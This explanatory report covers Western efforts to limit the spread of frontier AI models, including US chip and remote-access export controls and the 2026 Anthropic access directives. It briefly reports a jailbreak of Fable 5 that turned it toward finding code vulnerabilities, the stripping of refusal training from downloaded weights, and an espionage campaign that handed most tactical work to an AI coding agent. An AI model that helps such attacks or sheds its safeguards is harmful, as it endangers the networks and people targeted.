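# How Western governments try to limit the spread of frontier AI models

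## What it means for a frontier model to spread

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. They write software, answer graduate-level science questions and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same skills help people break into networks or build weapons, so Western governments have begun to limit who can obtain the most capable models.

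*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how US export controls moved from hardware to models. The United States imposed controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. A rule of January 2025 extended export controls to the most advanced models, but a new administration repealed it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told one company, Anthropic, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. The European Union instead attached duties to the models that companies offer on its market.

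All these measures try to limit proliferation, a term from nuclear policy. Here it means the spread of a model, or of equal capability, to people whom neither its developer nor its government supervises. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) names proliferation as one of three problems that set frontier models apart from other software. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This is narrower than the everyday definition, which is simply the most capable models at the time. The two definitions mostly cover the same models, but once a better model appears, an older one may no longer fit the everyday definition, even though any danger it posed remains.

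### Weights, access and compute

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network enormous quantities of text and other data, checks the output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a file containing a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model. They can also alter it by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning), which changes the weights. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, but this behavior also depends largely on the weights, so someone with the file can remove it through further training.

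Developers differ in how much of this they let other people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists seven levels of access. At the first, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself. At the second, people can use it through a hosted application such as a chatbot. At the third, a customer's own software can send the model requests and receive answers over the internet through an API (application programming interface), and at the fourth, the customer can also fine-tune the model through the API. At these four levels the model is closed, because the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a licensed host. At the other three, the model is open-weight, which means anyone may download the weights. These three levels differ in what training data and code are released with the weights and in how permissive the licence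 is.

People often call such models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The missing parts matter little for proliferation, which requires only the weights.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, and that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. Laws use training compute because it is a useful proxy for capability, as Epoch AI notes, and because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The EU AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25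 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". The proxy is imperfect because better data or a better algorithm can produce the same ability with less compute.

### The cost of training and the cost of copying

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored in the 4-bit format that SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists for it, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is somewhat larger because the format also stores scaling factors. Transferring 1.4 terabytes takes about 19 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, or about 31 hours over a household line of 100 megabits per second. The file also fits on a portable drive.

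To train a frontier model, developers run tens of thousands of chips side by side for months. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so it would need more than 600 years to complete the 2×10^25 operations used to train GPT-4. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of those ranges give a cost of about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, and the true figure presumably lies between them. That covers only the final training run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total research and development spending on compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments that someone who steals or downloads a model never has to repeat.

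Running the copy costs money. The weights alone would fill the memory of eighteen H100s (80 gigabytes each), which rules out a laptop. Renting those chips costs between $27 and $54 an hour at Epoch AI's prices, so a criminal group or a small company could afford them. Anderljung and colleagues concluded in 2023, when the most advanced models still cost tens of millions of dollars to make, that far more people can afford to misuse such a model than to create one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system now costs hundreds of millions to make, so the gap has widened.

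Training a model at the frontier is hard, but training one to a fixed level of capability is much less so. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 one site could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. Algorithms are also improving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. A well-funded latecomer can therefore usually build a model that matches the frontier of a few years ago.

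### Five routes

Four of the five ways in which a frontier model spreads spare the recipient most of the training bill.

The developer may publish the weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, put Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 27 July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Someone may steal a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the nearest example is a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. Theft can also happen before a model is released, so a developer who decides against release still has to protect the weights.

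A rival can imitate a model through its API by distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that researchers at Stanford University did this in March 2023 with answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600. That figure leaves out what Meta had already spent on LLaMA, the model the researchers started from. Distillation cannot by itself produce a model better than the best existing one, but it can bring a rival's model closer to it at low cost, even when the stronger model's weights are not public.

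People who should not have access to a model may use it through the developer's own service. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state ran an espionage campaign through ordinary commercial accounts on Anthropic's coding agent, without obtaining the model's weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group targeted roughly thirty organisations and left an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the AI system.

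Finally, another developer may reach the same capability independently. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. By December of that year DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had trained Gopher, which beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. Researchers disagree about how much know-how this takes. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought the technical barriers were often low, because many leading models used simple methods and freely available data. In 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski counted the leading laboratories' accumulated experience among the things "which money alone does not buy". Both views may be right for their time, since the models of 2026 take far more chips and engineering to build than those of 2023.

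A measure that works on one route may do nothing on the next:

| Route | What the recipient ends up with | Measures that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the weights | The model itself, for good | Testing and risk assessment before release; conditions or limits on publishing |
| Theft of the weights | The model itself, for good | Security standards for developers and data centres; criminal law |
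| Distillation through the API | Another model with some of the same abilities | Limits on accounts and volume of use; detection of mass querying; penalties for imitators |
| Direct use | Answers, for as long as the account works | Identity checks; licences for foreign access; early release to vetted users only |
| Independent development | A model of its own | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; rules on rented computing power |

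Chip controls cover more of the table than any other control, because every model needs chips to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should therefore place their controls on hardware, since weights are files that anyone can distribute instantly, more like encryption than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The argument is strong for training, where a developer has to assemble tens of thousands of chips and enough power to run them, but much weaker for running a finished model on a few dozen chips, which are easy to rent and hard to notice.

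### What can be taken back

After launch, a developer that hosts its own model can still watch for suspicious use, cap the number of requests, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have seen them.

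Access to a frontier model can disappear and return quickly. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter.

Nobody can recall published weights. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person needs only one saved copy. A repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. Licence terms still apply, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence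 forbade it.

Access can be revoked, but closing an account does not recover data that an intruder has already stolen with the model's help or delete answers that a rival has already saved for distillation. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such answers, so even brief access can have lasting effects.

A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall them once they are published. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concludes that for open-weight models the whole burden falls on the checks before release. Some users see this permanence as the main attraction. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and no foreign government can switch off a model that a country has downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states keep such copies as insurance for this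 reason.

### Supplier and market jurisdictions

Which of these controls a government can use depends on where the developers are based. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, report that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. The United States is therefore nearly the only Western supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, as is Nvidia, whose chips most of them use. Washington can stop a chip, a file or a service before it leaves American control, and can do so for all foreign customers at once.

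The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia mostly import frontier models. Europe has developers of its own, such as Mistral in France, but most of the frontier models Europeans use come from abroad. An importing government can set terms for entry, such as documentation, testing or the reporting of serious incidents, and can fine companies that ignore them. If its market is large enough, a foreign developer may well prepare its model more carefully for all its customers, because maintaining a separate version for each region is expensive. But the government's heaviest sanction is to keep the model out of its own market. The EU cannot forbid an American company to sell to a third country or order it to keep selling to Europeans. In June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning, and the French president said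 publicly that European governments could not build on systems that might disappear overnight.

The United States can control supply only from American suppliers. When the developer is in Beijing, the United States is itself a market jurisdiction. It can restrict what its own companies and agencies use, and in July 2026 it was reportedly considering this for Chinese open-weight models, but it cannot decide whether the developer publishes the weights. The developer and the Chinese government, which has its own export controls, make that decision.

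## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

Export controls on chips take effect before a model exists. If a country's companies can neither buy nor rent the tens of thousands of advanced chips needed for a frontier model, they cannot train a rival in any useful time. They can still download an open-weight model from elsewhere, but their chips limit how many users they can serve. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), American officials justify the controls by citing fears that advanced computing could speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset the military balance.

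American export controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, such as Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. The controls still apply after someone builds the chip into a server in a third country.

### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection-speed criterion with performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop traders from routing chips through them, and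 to chips sent to a third country for an entity headquartered in China. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to work at full speed, to the controls.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further and rationed chips for most of the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement from which eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Canada, were largely exempt. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused licences. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among the dozens of countries in between. Companies in these countries could import chips only up to a national cap unless they had a special authorisation,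 which carried security conditions.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* describes a leaked draft from December 2024 that set the 2025 cap at 507 million TPP per country, or about 32,000 H100s. Developers were then training leading models on the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s and moving to about 100,000. Under the draft, even specially authorised data centres in these countries would have stayed about a year behind the largest clusters.

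The US Bureau of Industry and Security changed some of the draft's numbers before publication. The published rule let each buyer receive about 1,700 chips a year (26.9 million in total processing performance) without a licence. Companies with a worldwide authorisation had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. The rule also restricted exports of model weights.

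Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

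The older controls on China remained. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS also warned sellers in May 2025 that supplying data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The warning did not ban renting chips to Chinese companies.

US rules on direct sales to China loosened over the course of 2025. In April the US government required a licence for the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, but by August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same TPP as an H100, if the US government received 25 per cent. But about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government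 had not approved large shipments to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in the Tehran Times article *Jensen Huang's exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained* (2026).

### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. BIS had stated in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in South-East Asia met the demand. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly joined the leading importers of advanced American AI chips.

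The government's answer, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which is binding while BIS collects comments. It came a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, amid reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large quantities of Nvidia equipment. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to that scandal. BIS's press release (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

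The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. Suppose a data-centre company in Japan orders Nvidia servers and intends to rent some of them to a Chinese developer. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller also counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true.

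The seller therefore has to examine its customer's customers. BIS expects it to obtain evidence of the data centre's checks, including whether a tenant has Chinese or other restricted owners. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS also counts computing power rented to intermediaries, such as a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company or only provides models to one.

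BIS adds up an operator's capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as one facility, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that digital links count as well as physical ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find no clear answer on whether an operator must add separate restricted customers together. If it must, ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each would put the operator over the limit, although no tenant had enough chips to train a large model.

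The duty also continues after delivery. If the Japanese company first serves only Japanese customers and later takes on a large Chinese tenant, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them. The company holding the chips then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough to continue after that date. BIS did not define "significant", but WilmerHale infers that it probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. BIS decides applications case by case, so crossing the threshold does not mean automatic refusal.

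A separate part of the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese developer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination that requires a licence, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

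Section 744.24 excludes computing power used only by commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the data centre's supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion spares online shops and social media companies, but it would be hard to police because a tenant could train a language model on the same chips by changing the software.

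The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review explains that chips installed there have never left the country, so there is no export to license. Under this rule, a Chinese company can rent computing power in Texas without the permission that renting it in Malaysia would require. However, American authorities can reach the operator and its records much more easily in Texas.

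### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which at 16 bits means about 990 trillion, or roughly 10^15, operations per second. A tenant crosses the threshold of 12 million TPP with 758 H100s, or with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are rated at 36,000 each.

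No training run keeps its chips at top speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed 40 per cent of top speed, 757 H100s perform about 3×10^17 operations per second. Dividing the size of a training run by that number gives its length:

| Training run | Time on 757 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^24 FLOP | About four months | About 870 |
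| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold | Just over a year | About 2,900 |
| 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4 | Just over two years | About 5,800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Between ten and eleven years | About 29,000 |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic and no long interruptions. Doing the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic would take about half as long, because an H100 works twice as fast at that precision while its TPP stays the same. At 30 per cent of top speed, the last run would take about fourteen years. In either case, nobody trains a 10^26 model on a cluster of this size, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

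A tenant below the limit can still train a model of 3×10^24 FLOP from scratch in four months, an ordinary length for a training run. It can also fine-tune much larger models, including open-weight ones, and test ideas for a bigger run elsewhere. If it wants to serve customers, 757 H100s could hold about forty copies of Kimi K3, at eighteen chips each, and each copy could answer many requests at once. A company might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers and use each cluster for a separate job. It would have to connect the clusters to combine them in one training run, and they might then count as linked.

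BIS chose a strict limit by its own earlier standards. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. But the limit looks odd beside the policy on direct sales, because Washington was prepared to let Chinese companies buy far more computing power than it lets them rent abroad without a licence. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong have nearly 800 times the computing power that triggers the rental rule. If one developer could run them all together at 40 per cent of top speed, they would complete 10^26 FLOP in about five days. In practice the chips would go to many buyers, who would use them largely for other work.

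### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS maintains that some of these rentals were illegal before November 2026. It bases this on the October 2023 phrase covering chips exported "for an entity" in China. On this reading, an exporter already needed a licence to ship chips to a third country if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, which BIS takes to mean using more than half of the centre's computing power. The agency urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

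Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". BIS had told companies for years that selling computing capacity was not an export, and in May 2025 it warned that training for Chinese companies was a red flag, which suggests that such training was not already forbidden. BIS's reading is most plausible where an operator built a data centre for one Chinese tenant, because the chips could naturally be described as "for" that tenant. It is harder to accept for a general cloud provider whose largest customer happened to be Chinese.

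BIS may also lack the legal power to regulate rentals at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents time on a chip receives none of these. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over access through cloud services. WilmerHale observes that this support suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, and it will lapse unless the outgoing Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

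BIS has tried to avoid the problem by regulating the chips instead of the service, so it describes a change of tenant as a transfer. If a court rejected that argument, the licences for shipping chips to the five countries would probably remain valid, because they concern physical exports. The court would be more likely to strike down the part of the rule that applies to chips already installed abroad.

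### Smuggling and enforcement

Trade statistics are a poor guide to smuggling because they record where chips crossed a border but not whether a smuggler or a cloud company imported them. The surge in chip imports to South-East Asia is consistent with chips passing through to China, but the National Law Review attributes it mainly to data centres built to rent out computing power, which appeared to be lawful at the time.

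Criminal cases provide firmer evidence of smuggling, but on a smaller scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Investigators reached that figure by examining individual shipments, so it is a minimum for one network and is little help in estimating the total smuggled.

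The sums in the Megaspeed affair are larger and much less certain. The Information, a technology news site, reported that companies linked to Megaspeed's former executive had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chip sales since 2023. Tehran Times describes these as sales through Chinese companies, while HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) describes them as sales to China. The difference matters because a Chinese-owned intermediary can supply a data centre in Malaysia without any chip reaching China. The $7.5 billion is not an estimate of smuggled goods under either description.

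Official inquiries have not settled the question. In February 2026, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the executive had committed suspected offences involving false declarations in server purchases, but gave her a warning for providing inaccurate information. Their investigation of Megaspeed remained open. In the United States, the attorney general said in November that his department had reached no conclusion on the separate allegation that she had spied for China, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously", according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026).

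The affair also exposed weaknesses in enforcement. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods. The Treasury, the State Department and the trade representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, but the treasury secretary complained that Commerce had frustrated attempts to do so, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. The New York Times found that Commerce had added no company to the list for more than a year, according to Tehran Times. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that fines for violations are rising while government training and outreach for exporters have slowed.

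The November rule makes enforcement harder because BIS has to judge whether thousands of pages of customer checks, which sellers collect from foreign data centres, are true. An operator that lies about who owns a tenant may go unnoticed unless someone inspects the site or reports the operator. Governments in the region can help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

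Technical checks could replace some of the paperwork. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This would expose a chip smuggled from Malaysia to China. Detecting a Chinese company that rents the use of a chip in Malaysia would still depend on the customer checks.

### The effect on Chinese chipmakers

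Critics argue that the controls strengthen the Chinese chipmakers they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, and those orders pay for better chips. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the Diffusion Rule on related grounds, arguing that caps on American exports would leave other countries' markets open to Chinese chipmakers. Transformer replied in January 2025 that Chinese suppliers could not yet take advantage of this. None of the fifty leading AI clusters used Chinese chips, and Huawei was struggling to make enough of them for China, partly because separate controls kept the best chipmaking equipment out of Chinese factories.

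That evidence is nearly two years old, and Chinese production may have improved since. Other evidence also suggests that computing power has been scarce in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Chinese developers also rented chips abroad, which they would have had less reason to do if they had enough good ones at home. Some of that demand surely came from serving foreign customers, so the rentals are an imprecise measure of the shortage. Chinese companies have still built very large models, such as Kimi K3. The shortage more plausibly limits how many such models they can train and how many people can use them.

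The H200 episode also seems to count against the critics' argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on Nvidia. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing held up the shipments and steered companies towards domestic suppliers, even though, as Tehran Times notes, those companies still wanted Nvidia's products. Beijing seems determined to build its own industry whether or not American chips are for sale. A critic could answer that years of controls created that determination, and that the change in American policy in 2025 came too late to undo it.

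The November rule further restricts Chinese chip designers. A company in China could previously design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it, if the factory could show that the chip fell outside the controls. BIS has now removed several ways of showing this. The change cuts Chinese designers off from some of the world's best factories, but it also sends their orders to Chinese factories that need the business to improve. The rule also affects some designers in friendly countries, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that do not already have BIS approval.

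## Export controls on model weights and on access to models

Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they don't affect existing ones. The US government has tried two ways of keeping finished American models from foreign users. The first was the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, which BIS never enforced and has since deleted. The second was the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which led to two models going offline within hours.

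### Classification 4E091

American export regulations sort controlled goods, software and technology into numbered classifications. Besides its caps on chips, the AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Officials wanted to keep such models away from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

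The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send these weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of eighteen allied countries. Companies from these countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines and was outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

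The rule also applied to models trained abroad. If a Brazilian company trained a large enough model in a data centre that used American-controlled chips, the weights and any fine-tuned version fell under American law, even if no American had worked on the model.

BIS left open-weight models out of the rule for a practical reason given by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, which is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since withholding them would achieve little. A closed model counted as weaker if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

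If the best open-weight model had abilities that took 3×10^26 FLOP to produce, a closed model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP would be exempt, even though it exceeded the basic threshold. The control therefore loosened whenever anyone, including a developer in China, published a stronger open-weight model.

A model's average benchmark score can obscure the ability that worries a government most. In July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, according to the National Law Review. But when British and American government testers tried it on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. So a closed model could be much more useful to a hacker than Kimi K3 without scoring higher overall, and the exclusion could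 still have exempted its weights from export controls.

Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and the eighteen allies, so a Chinese engineer at a laboratory in San Francisco could work on the weights without a licence. The rule did not restrict people who used a model through an API, because they never received the weights.

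### From non-enforcement to deletion

4E091, the control on model weights, stayed in the regulations with the rest of the Diffusion Rule after the administration stopped enforcing the rule, though many people assumed it was gone. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters in May 2026 to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to pursue a violation. The National Law Review noted that Commerce could start enforcing the control on weights without a new rule, a comment period or any notice. The government acknowledged non-enforcement in the Federal Register, its official journal, only once, and only for chips.

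Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The chip rule of 19 November 2026 removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. Holland & Knight report that it also removed the provision on models trained abroad and the licence exception for allied companies. The controls BIS added in the same rule concern chips, so American regulations no longer have a classification for model weights.

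4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026. It would have been of little use to Commerce, because Anthropic was not sending its weights abroad.

### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days before the government intervened. The model was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the company received an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The licence requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles.

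Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The press soon reported that the government had acted because a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

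According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

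These accounts are partly compatible, since someone who can get a model to find flaws in code can repair or exploit them. They differ on how much Fable 5 added to what other models already offered, and there is not enough public evidence to settle that. As Tech Policy Press noted at the time, nearly everything known about the case came second-hand, often from people with a stake in it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny the report about Jassy.

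Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not change the requirement for Fable 5, the model most customers had been using.

A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. DW reports that Anthropic had made commitments in return, including to look for and address security problems. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

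Mythos 5 returned on different terms. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the third letter as ending the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations that the government had approved. It planned to coordinate with the government before extending access to other partners at home and abroad, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The National Law Review described the same restriction in July. The restriction seems to have rested on an understanding between the company and the government, which is harder for an outsider to challenge than a licence requirement.

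One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to strike down the directive. Legion is an American company that builds software for lawyers, and it employs developers in Canada who had been using Fable 5. It claimed the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued, among other grounds, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

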